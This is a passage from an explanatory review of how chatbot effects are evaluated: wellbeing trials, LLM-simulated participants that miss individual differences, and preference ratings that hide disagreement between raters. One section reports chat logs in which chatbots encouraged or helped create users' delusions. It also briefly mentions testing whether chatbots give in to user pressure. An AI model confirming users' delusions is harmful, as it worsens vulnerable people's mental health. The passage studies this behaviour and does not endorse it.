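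Even accurate classifiers would not show whether the chatbot caused the harm, because usage logs contain no comparable group of people without a chatbot. People who are already lonely or distressed may also use chatbots more, so heavy users could be worse off than light users even if the chatbot affected nobody.

### Average wellbeing and heavy users

Trials that follow people for weeks can provide some of the missing comparisons. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice versions, and to a type of conversation topic. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial.

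Average loneliness fell slightly, but people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more at the end of the trial, even after adjustment for their starting levels. When Phang and colleagues divided the same participants into tenths by total use, the heaviest users socialised significantly less and became significantly more emotionally dependent.

An average can hide this pattern, but the trial doesn't establish that the chatbot caused either part of it. Everyone used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays may explain the average improvement. Participants also chose how long to talk. Someone who had a bad month might have talked more because of it, and adjusting for their loneliness at the start would not account for that.

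The random assignment allows a fair comparison between voice and text. However, the researchers held daily use constant in their main comparison, which can make it misleading because the assigned version affected daily use. People with the more engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day break, but had no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing.

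The effect did not vary with how much time people had spent using AI each day, but it was larger among people who had held their ChatGPT accounts for longer. This suggests that daily use does not identify the people at risk, at least for loneliness.

The trial may have missed some of the most dependent users, since it accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey. Of the written comments from the two-week group, 41.5% described better social interactions, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed ones. These are people's own impressions, and some of the changes would have happened anyway.

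A small group may also benefit greatly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 3% of users of the companion app Replika reported that it had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. It also reviews experiments in which companion chatbots temporarily relieved loneliness, in one case about as much as talking to a human stranger.

### Do the rates only mirror the population?

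OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms and distress exist in every society, so some of its conversations will involve them. This reasonably explains much of what it found, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would have many users in crisis even if it affected nobody's mental health.

OpenAI did not give population figures for comparison, and suitable ones would be hard to find. Health surveys often count people who had a condition during the past year, while OpenAI counted people whose messages showed possible signs of one during a single week. Many people who are ill never mention it to a chatbot. A higher rate among users would not prove the chatbot made them ill, because people who are unwell may be more likely to seek it out.

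A matching rate would not prove the chatbot harmless either. The chatbot might prolong some people's episodes and shorten others', leaving the number of people with symptoms in any week unchanged. It might also make existing delusions more severe without creating new ones.

Transcripts provide evidence that chatbots sometimes contribute to the problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 19 logs from users or relatives who reported psychological harm. All of the users showed delusional thinking, which the chatbot often encouraged or helped to create. Because the researchers collected only cases of reported harm, the logs can't show how common such cases are or how these users would have fared without a chatbot. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on wellbeing, similarly reports that people in some subgroups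 become dependent on chatbots or replace human contact with them, but that studies have not yet measured how much chatbots cause these problems across the population.

The population explanation is about how many vulnerable people use a chatbot, which a developer has little control over. The developer has much more control over how often the chatbot confirms a delusion when a user expresses one. Publishing that rate, with the number of such conversations, would show a failure that is hidden in the rate across all users.

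## Simulated participants who match human averages but not individual people

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot on simulated users because a test on real people would have been costly and ethically difficult. Other researchers use simulated participants for similar reasons. These are language models prompted to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. They cost little, answer almost immediately, can complete long questionnaires without fatigue, and can replace people who are hard to recruit.

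So far, simulated participants reproduce average answers much better than they reproduce differences between people. If they differed from one another as real people do, they might also show who gains and who loses from talking to a chatbot. An evaluator could then test the same simulated person in both the conversation and the control condition, which is impossible with a real person.

### Building and checking a simulator

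The simplest way to simulate a participant is to give a model a persona, such as an age, gender and education, and ask how that person would respond. A "digital twin" uses much more information, such as one real person's earlier survey answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people from interviews about their lives. The twins reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

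According to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, researchers usually validate a simulator by showing that it agrees with people in one setting, then use it in a related setting where they have no human data. Agreement may mean that effects have the same direction, answers have a similar distribution, or readers can't tell simulated answers from real ones.

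Few validations check individuals. Of the 52 papers in Ahn and colleagues' review, 35 tested only item means, 11 tested distributions, and six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. All six averaged an error or agreement score over the answers, and a simulator can score well on such a measure without any information that distinguishes one participant from another. For example, if most people rate a policy between 60 and 80, a simulator that predicts 70 for everyone will usually be off by no more than 10 points.

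### The parts of an answer

Ahn and colleagues divided each answer into an item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the person's deviation from it. They then divided the deviation into noise and a stable part that recurs when the same person answers again. The stable part has two components. The person signal is how far someone's answers tend to lie above or below other people's across all questions, and the person-by-item signal is the rest, which is specific to each question.

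For example, suppose the average rating of a policy is 60 and one person rates it 80. This person's ratings are usually 3 points above average on all subjects, and they like this policy 12 points more than that habit would predict. On the day of the survey they also happened to answer 5 points higher than they normally would. Their answer is then

80 = 60 (item mean) + 3 (person) + 12 (person-by-item) + 5 (noise).

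Estimating how much of the 20-point deviation is noise requires repeated answers from the same person. Ahn and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 people answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. They subtracted the item means and correlated each person's first deviations with their second. The correlation was .612. If noise is unrelated between the two occasions, this correlation equals the stable share of the variance in deviations. Repeated crossover trials use the same reasoning to separate individual effects from chance.

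About 61.2% of the variance in deviations was therefore stable. This is the most that any simulator could explain, because the rest was noise, which can't be predicted. A hierarchical model divided the stable part into 6.4 percentage points of person signal and 54.8 points of person-by-item signal. Most of the stable difference between people is thus in how they respond to particular questions, and knowing that someone gives high ratings in general would explain little of it.

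### The item-mean baseline

Ahn and colleagues tested simulators that other researchers had built for four datasets. The Megastudy used digital twins to predict how people from the same pool as Twin-2K-500 would answer in new studies. ANES is an American election survey, from which Ahn and colleagues used four questions on political attitudes. SocSci210 contains 210 social science experiments, 40 of which the simulator had not seen in training.

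They compared each simulator with the item-mean baseline, which predicts that a person will give the average answer of the other participants. The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100, but their definitions differ between datasets, so scores can be compared only between the last two columns of the same row.

| Dataset | Simulator | Correlation of item means | Variance in deviations explained | Simulator's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy |
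|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | .774 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | .69 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| ANES | GPT-3 | Too few items | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | .57 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

In the Megastudy, questions with higher average human answers tended to have higher average simulated answers. This is an ecological correlation, with questions as the groups, so it doesn't show whether the simulator can predict how people differ. The simulators explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in people's deviations, which corresponds to correlations of about .14 to .33. In Twin-2K-500, the simulator explained less than a tenth of what the retest shows is predictable.

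The simulators' predictions did contain a small amount of information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned each Megastudy participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, the variance explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% across 10,000 reassignments. But this information did not make up for the simulators' other errors, and the baseline was more accurate in all four datasets.

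If a simulator fails to beat a baseline that uses other people's answers to the same question, that undermines the claim that its accuracy comes from knowing the individual. The comparison may seem unfair, because a researcher who had those answers might not need a simulator at all. A simulator that fails to beat the baseline could still be useful for new questions.

Scores that compare a twin's accuracy with a person's own consistency should also be read against this baseline. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the accuracy test from the original Twin-2K-500 study, the simulator reached 89.0% of the participants' own retest accuracy, while predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6%. The 85% that Park and colleagues reported for their interview-based twins is therefore hard to interpret without the same comparison. The interviews did help, since twins built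 only from demographic details did worse.

Most of the simulators also failed at the intermediate level, distributional agreement. In three of the datasets, the standard deviation of their answers to a typical question was 49% to 63% of the human figure, though in ANES it was about right. The distributions also differed in shape, so rescaling the simulated answers to match the human spread would not have corrected them.

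### Why more information helped so little

Richer personas improved individual predictions in the Megastudy. With an empty persona, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variance in deviations. Demographic details raised this to 2.19%, and the full record of a participant's earlier surveys raised it to 4.44%. None of the other models the original researchers tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better with the full record.

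A persona can help predict the person-by-item signal only if it contains something relevant to the question. In Twin-2K-500, the signal the simulator recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about people's own support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 questions outside that task. People's own answers contained about as much of this signal in both sets, so the difference was not simply due to noisier answers to the 29 questions.

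The models also seem to miss some of the information in the personas. Ahn and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to the same survey records, training it on other participants' answers to each question. It explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models did but still well short of 61.2%. The language models didn't have those extra answers, so the comparison shows what the records could predict rather than which method is better.

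Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a particular kind of data, improved agreement with people at one level but worsened it at the others. In the Megastudy, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its simulated answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, which on its own would suggest that the training had worked. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points, and the correlation between simulated and human item means fell from .77 to .59.

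In SocSci210, a fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations for experiments used in its training and 0.73% for new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without this fine-tuning, explained 1.77% for the new experiments. The benefit of fine-tuning therefore did not extend to new experiments, where a simulator would be most useful.

Two other studies found similar limits with different people and newer models. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel that surveys the same households repeatedly. They gave models a person's background and earlier answers, then asked them to predict later ones. GPT-5.4 matched the respondent's answer 47.8% of the time without any personal information, and 53.1% of the time with the best persona, which included the earlier answers most relevant to each question. That persona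 also brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the human one.

Jia and colleagues also grouped respondents by how they answered and checked whether their personas fell into the same groups. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best score was .133 in the main set of surveys, and most scores were 0. Errors were more common for people with unusual patterns of answers but about equally common across gender, age and type of household, so checking accuracy only by demographic group would miss this problem.

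Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 47 text-generating models on a survey of Lithuanian employees, scoring how well each reproduced the sample as a whole. The newest release scored clearly below an earlier one in five of ten product lines and clearly above in none. They also tested 14 models that return a probability for every possible answer. All 14 predicted individuals' answers worse than a forecast based only on how often other respondents gave each answer.

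The personas were a large part of the problem in that survey because they contained little relevant information. A regression trained on the same eleven facts about each employee improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%, so a more capable model could hardly have done much better with them.

### Matching responses is not matching effects

A simulator can predict people's responses badly and the effect of a treatment well, or the other way round:

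| | Control average | Treated average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| Simulator A | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Simulator B | 62 | 62 | 0 |

Simulator B is closer to the human averages in both conditions but misses the effect completely. Simulator A is 10 points too low in both conditions, so its errors cancel out when the effect is calculated as the difference between them.

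In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested how often good response fit comes with good effect fit. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each simulated every participant. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees people planted by completing a task.

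The simulated answers differed from the real ones by an average of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale. Two regressions fitted to human answers did only slightly better, with errors of about 23 points. But the simulators' estimates of average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the rank correlation between errors in responses and errors in effects was only .10, so countries with more realistic answers did not reliably have more accurate effects.

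Li and Ji then chose prompts by testing which ones best reproduced the control group's answers, as a researcher without experimental results would. The best prompt showed the model how six similar real people had answered. It reduced the error in responses for all three models, but it increased the error in effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of tree planting, the error in effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

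Another prompt asked the model to work out the person's values and beliefs before predicting an answer. It reduced the error in effects in eight of the nine combinations but did not consistently improve response fit, so a researcher who selected prompts by response fit could easily have rejected it.

Part of the measured error comes from sampling noise in the human experiment. If the sample were spread evenly over the 62 countries and 12 conditions, each cell would have only about 80 people. With a standard deviation of 25 points in the answers, even a perfect simulator would then miss the observed effect in a cell by about 3 points on average. This noise also weakens the correlation between the two kinds of error. But it can't explain why the six-example prompt made the results worse, because Li and Ji compared all the prompts with the same observed effects.

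Beliefs and actions were also too strongly correlated among the simulated participants. The correlation between belief in climate change and planting trees was .11 among real people and .39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini with the basic prompt. This matters especially for influence evaluations, because the petition experiments found only a weak relationship between changing opinions and collecting signatures. A simulator that predicts people's actions from their attitudes would probably overstate that relationship.

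Li and Ji found no consistent relationship between response fit and effect fit in two further experiments, with 20,785 participants in total. All three experiments concerned climate change, and the models were small and fairly old. Newer models may predict effects better, but researchers would have to compare their predictions with real effects to find out.

### Simulated persuasion

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) paired each simulated participant with a real one. They had 391 people in Britain give their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models then predicted each person's final view, on a five-point scale, from the person's initial view, their demographic and personality traits, and the same comments.

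Five of the six models showed no statistically significant bias in the average final view. GPT-5-Mini came closest to the human average, missing it by 0.01 points, because its errors in opposite directions almost cancelled out. Its predictions for individuals were still off by 0.82 points on average. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest individual errors, at 0.64 points.

The models also changed their simulated views more often than real people changed theirs, but by less each time. This matters for an evaluator looking for people who react unusually, because simulated participants could make the split system from the first section look more like the uniform one. The models couldn't identify which comments people would find convincing either, and the correlations between their rankings and the participants' own were close to zero.

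The results depended on giving the models each person's real initial views. When the models had to guess these views from personas, all six produced biased final views. Removing demographic and personality details while keeping the real initial views made no consistent difference. Simulations of online debates usually run for many rounds, so even one that begins with real people's views may become less accurate as errors accumulate.

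*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions and mark the replies that succeed. The test used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. The models played the writer of the post and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

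The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Some accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words not in their original post, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the post's wording. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people, so combining their answers would not solve the problem.

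Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because one post contains little information about its writer and the same person might have reacted differently on another day. Without repeated judgements, there is no equivalent of the 61.2% ceiling, so it is unclear how much better a perfect simulator could do.

Simulated users also take part in tests of chatbots. For example, a model may play a user who keeps disagreeing, to test whether the chatbot gives in to pressure. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user said. Several models wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared how often these messages disputed the chatbot's reply or insisted on the user's position.

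| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | +12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | +8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | +6.4 |

The results for the Claude models are less precise because they come from only about 200 conversations. Even so, the table shows that how much simulated users push back overall is separate from how much their pushback depends on the chatbot's behaviour. Claude Opus pushed back far more than real users did, but it did respond to being challenged. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate closer to the real users' rate without making it more sensitive to challenges.

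Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that another model labeled false, Luna disagreed with the chatbot 58% of the time, even though it was playing the person who had made the claim. Real users disagreed 12% of the time. A test with Luna as the user would therefore put the most pressure on a chatbot when the chatbot was wrong, and would reveal less about whether it gives in to a mistaken user.

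Huang did not randomly assign challenges and endorsements, so the real users' 12-point difference may partly reflect differences between the conversations. The comparison between simulators and real users is more reliable because the simulators continued the same conversations.

### A group that behaves like people who are not like people

Simulators can also match how a group changes over time without matching its individual members. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models as the players. In each round, a player chose to cooperate with all their neighbours in a network or defect against all of them. If two neighbours cooperated, they earned 7 points each. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected,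 neither earned anything.

Nine models produced very different levels of cooperation, and the researchers chose the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4, for their main tests. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then settled at similar levels in two differently shaped networks. These matches are less impressive because the researchers had selected the model for its resemblance to the human average in one of the networks.

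In the grid-shaped network, the simulated players varied much less than the human players. People cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players. The simulated players averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. In a game of 50 rounds, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points among players with identical tendencies, so the simulated players' tendencies may hardly have differed. In the other network, the standard deviation was 15 points for simulated players and 16 for people.

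The simulated players also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done in the previous round. Replacing a fifth of them with players who chose at random made some results more realistic but did not correct this. Because the simulated players follow different rules from people, the simulation could match the original curve and still give the wrong answer if the game changed, for instance if the players who cooperate least were removed.

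### What simulators are good for

The strongest case for using language models to simulate participants comes from average effects. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison by Hewitt and co-authors in which a language model's predicted effects correlated at about .85 with the real effects in 70 survey experiments. In another comparison of 156 psychology and management experiments, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects.

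These results are compatible with those of Li and Ji, because a correlation can be high when larger predicted effects go with larger real ones, even if the predicted sizes are wrong. The models in both comparisons overestimated effects. In the 156 experiments, the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. A simulator may therefore help a researcher choose which of twenty messages to test on people, but it is a poor way to establish that a message has any effect. It may also have learned some published results during training, which would help it predict old experiments better than new ones.

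Evaluators can make simulated averages more reliable by combining them with human data, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. The basic calculation is

adjusted average = simulated average + average of (human answer − simulated answer).

The last term comes from people who have both a real and a simulated answer. Suppose 10,000 simulated answers average 62, and 500 randomly chosen people answer 4 points lower on average than their simulated counterparts. The adjusted average is then 58. The correction removes the simulator's average bias if the 500 people come from the same population.

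How much precision this adjustment adds depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals, even though the goal is to estimate an average. If simulated answers explain 4.4% of the variance in real answers, as in the Megastudy, the best version of the adjustment reduces the variance of the estimate by at most 4.4%, which is like having 523 participants instead of 500. Better individual predictions would reduce the variance further, but at present the gain on a typical question may not be worth much effort.

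Ahn and colleagues argue that the required level of agreement depends on the intended use. Together with the findings on treatment effects, this suggests different tests for different uses:

| Use | What the simulator needs to match | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding which questions get higher average answers | The order of item means | Fairly good on several sets of questions |
| Estimating an average answer | The item means themselves | Off by 8.6 points on average in the Megastudy |
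| Estimating how many people hold extreme views | The distribution of answers | Usually too narrow, but better with relevant earlier answers |
| Choosing treatments to test on people | The order of real average effects | Good in some collections of experiments |
| Estimating the size of an average effect | Real effects in similar experiments | Often too large |
| Predicting a particular person's answer | That person's deviations from item means | Little better than chance once item means are removed |

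An average error of 8.6 points is too large for many influence evaluations, because average effects in persuasion experiments are often that size or smaller. Jia and colleagues recommend simulated participants mainly for designing surveys and testing early drafts, where mistakes do little harm and real people will answer the final version.

Estimating the fraction of people harmed would require more from digital twins than any use in the table. A twin can go through both the conversation and the control condition, which gives an estimate of the effect on an individual. But the real person experiences only one condition, so researchers can check only one of the twin's two predictions. Even a twin that matched every answer its person ever gave could be wrong about what they would have said in the other condition.

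Researchers can test such predictions for groups. Before a randomised experiment, they could use each participant's twin to predict whether the conversation would help or harm that person. If the twins are informative, then among the people predicted to be harmed, those assigned to the conversation should do worse, on average, than those assigned to the control condition.

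## How averaged preference ratings conceal disagreement

Simulated participants tend to differ less than real people do, but averaging can hide disagreement even when all the answers come from real people. As with the Arena votes, a 60% win rate for response A over response B may come from raters who each sometimes prefer A and sometimes B, or from two groups, one that always prefers A and one that always prefers B. In the second case, a developer who gives everyone A gives the same 40% of people the response they like less every time.

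### What a second judgement reveals

Asking the same raters to judge the same pair again can separate the two cases. If everyone chooses A with a probability of 0.6, and chance affects each choice independently, raters repeat their first choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If everyone has a fixed favourite, they always repeat it. Many populations lie in between:

| Raters | Votes for A | Same choice both times |
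|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% |
| Two thirds favour A and one third favour B, and all choose their favourite 80% of the time | 60% | 68% |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 60% | 100% |

In general,

repeat rate = w² + (1 − w)² + 2V,

where w is A's share of the votes and V is the variance, across raters, in the probability of choosing A. In the middle row V is 0.08, so the probability has a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points between raters.

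*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of how consistently people choose between chatbot responses written with and without personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, or 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. Someone who favoured one response in each pair and chose it 80% of the time would repeat their choice about as often as the participants did overall. But each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the result doesn't show how much they disagreed with one another. Measuring that would require many raters to judge the same pair twice.

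The second showing should also reverse the order of the responses, because a rater who always picks the one on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order when annotators repeated their ratings of how similar two responses were. The annotators gave the same overall rating on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 repeats.

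### What a Bradley–Terry score rewards

Evaluators seldom collect repeat judgements and usually pool the votes into one score. Developers also train chatbots on pooled votes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to give higher scores to the responses people chose, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, applied so that each response, rather than each competitor, has a strength.

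Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what these strengths mean when votes depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who cast it. They proved that, with unlimited votes and every pair compared equally often, the strengths rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others.

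The Borda winner need not be the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A:

| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest Borda count, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. The fitted Bradley–Terry strengths imply that B would beat A in about 58% of votes, but A actually wins 60%. An analyst who compared the fitted and actual results for each pair would notice the discrepancy. Removing C would put A first, even though C is nobody's favourite.

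B may well be the better choice for a chatbot that must give everyone the same response, because it is every rater's first or second choice, while 40% of raters like A least. But reporting that most people prefer B would be a mistake.

The rule also gives raters a reason to vote dishonestly. If the majority in the example pretended to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and the majority's favourite, A, would win.

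Votes also don't measure how much a response matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users vote on whether to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 point to each of them, while it is worth +10 points to each low-income user. Showing it would benefit users by 1.2 points on average, but 80% would vote against it. If it were worth only +2 points to each low-income user, the votes would be the same, but showing it would leave users worse off by 0.4 points on average.

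For this reason, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit, however many votes it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the Bradley–Terry ranking does match average benefit when raters' departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each. Careless slips might meet this condition, but conflicting values usually would not, because they affect some responses much more than others. Giving less weight to strong feelings can still be an advantage, since it limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences.

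### Datasets that record who rated what

Researchers can study disagreement directly if a dataset identifies its raters and several people judge the same item. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In a second set, people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each.

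Most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation. If 30% of people would call a conversation unsafe, a random group of three raters has about a one-in-three chance of including none of them, which would make the label look unanimous.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models and rate their responses. Even the model that the American sample chose most often was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when compared with up to three others.

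Kirk and colleagues also simulated using the ratings of 100 people to choose one model for all Americans. Sampling only white participants tended to produce a better result for the population as a whole than a representative sample did, but a worse one for people who were not white. A developer who compared only the overall averages would have picked the sampling method that was worse for the minority.

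*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with data from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

| Dataset | Raters | Material | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, 350-conversation set | 123 | 350 conversations | 123 |
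| PRISM | 1,500 | 8,011 conversations | Usually 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, which makes the conversations realistic but disagreement harder to measure. Two people who rate a model differently may have different tastes or may simply have asked about different things. But Kirk and colleagues found groups of participants who had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, and their preferences still differed.

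Preference data can also miss disagreement because the responses on offer are too alike. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, their responses matched the values that only 41% of people preferred. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four ordinary responses from a model contained none that expressed traditional values or none that emphasised economic and physical security, so people who wanted such a response could not choose it.

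Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional option from 15% to 60%. In further experiments, models trained on these more varied sets learned to favour particular values far more reliably. Another language model supplied the preferences, so the results show that the varied sets contain more usable information, not that people liked the resulting chatbots. Community Alignment uses the same technique, so its raters may disagree more often than people do about ordinary chatbot responses, which differ less from one another.

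*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 countries with about 500,000 preference examples. Language models generated the examples from the survey answers of 2,000 people, and no rater chose between the responses, so the dataset has some of the same limitations as simulated participants. A classifier could identify a person's country, out of five, 89% of the time from the original survey answers and 78% of the time from the generated examples. The examples therefore preserve much of the difference between countries, but this is weaker evidence that they preserve what each individual would choose.

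### Unstable answers and settled differences

When raters disagree, some may have answered carelessly or had no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for raters who contradicted themselves. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts and responses that the same person had rated, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart.

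The paper also examines PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Most ratings were fairly stable. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. The paper's headline inconsistency rate for PluriHarms, 36%, is less informative because it includes pairs of prompts that differed in how harmful they were.

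Removing unreliable raters can change the results. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half, and excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes results more permissive.

The scale could produce part of the same pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone with moderate views can vary in both directions. A filter meant to remove noise might then remove moderate or permissive raters, and the remaining raters would seem to agree more than people really do. The DICES team faced a similar problem when it excluded 19 raters for poor work. One warning sign it used was giving every conversation the same label, but a careful rater could also do this if they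 had a very high or low threshold for calling something unsafe.

A better test compares how much one person's repeated answers differ with how much different people's answers differ. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) uses an experiment in which people twice chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. One person's two choices were generally closer together than the choices of different people. If the differences had come only from random variation around a shared view, the two distances would have been about the same.

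Even perfectly consistent raters may interpret the same question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question won't reveal this, because each person will give the same answer as before. Clearer instructions might resolve this kind of disagreement, but they would not resolve one about values.

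### Leaderboards that change with the voter

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) ranked 28 models using votes from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models and chose a winner or declared a tie.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. But Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, and fifth and tenth among people aged 55 and over.

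A change in rank can exaggerate a change in preference. Many of the lower-ranked models had such similar scores that Petrova and colleagues could not reliably separate them, so a small change in votes could move a model several places. Group rankings are also less precise than the overall ranking because they use smaller samples. But chance doesn't easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics, because the recruited groups were similar in size. Participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have ranked models differently partly because they asked about different things.

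The PRISM rankings also differed by region. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and one version of Mistral ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that rankings varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, especially among the top ten models, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

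In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), people compared models' marketing ideas, and the model rankings were similar across age groups from 25 to 64. Rankings from the youngest and oldest groups differed more, but each group had fewer than 200 evaluations. Only 97 evaluations came from people aged 65 to 74, so even a win rate calculated from all of them would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

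Rankings can also differ by language because the models behave differently. Zhang and colleagues found that the models leaned less towards secular values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some models became more traditional in Hindi. A model might rank lower in Hindi because Hindi speakers have different tastes or because its Hindi responses express different values. Evaluators could separate these explanations by showing people in each country translations of the same responses, as Zhang and colleagues did in their survey.

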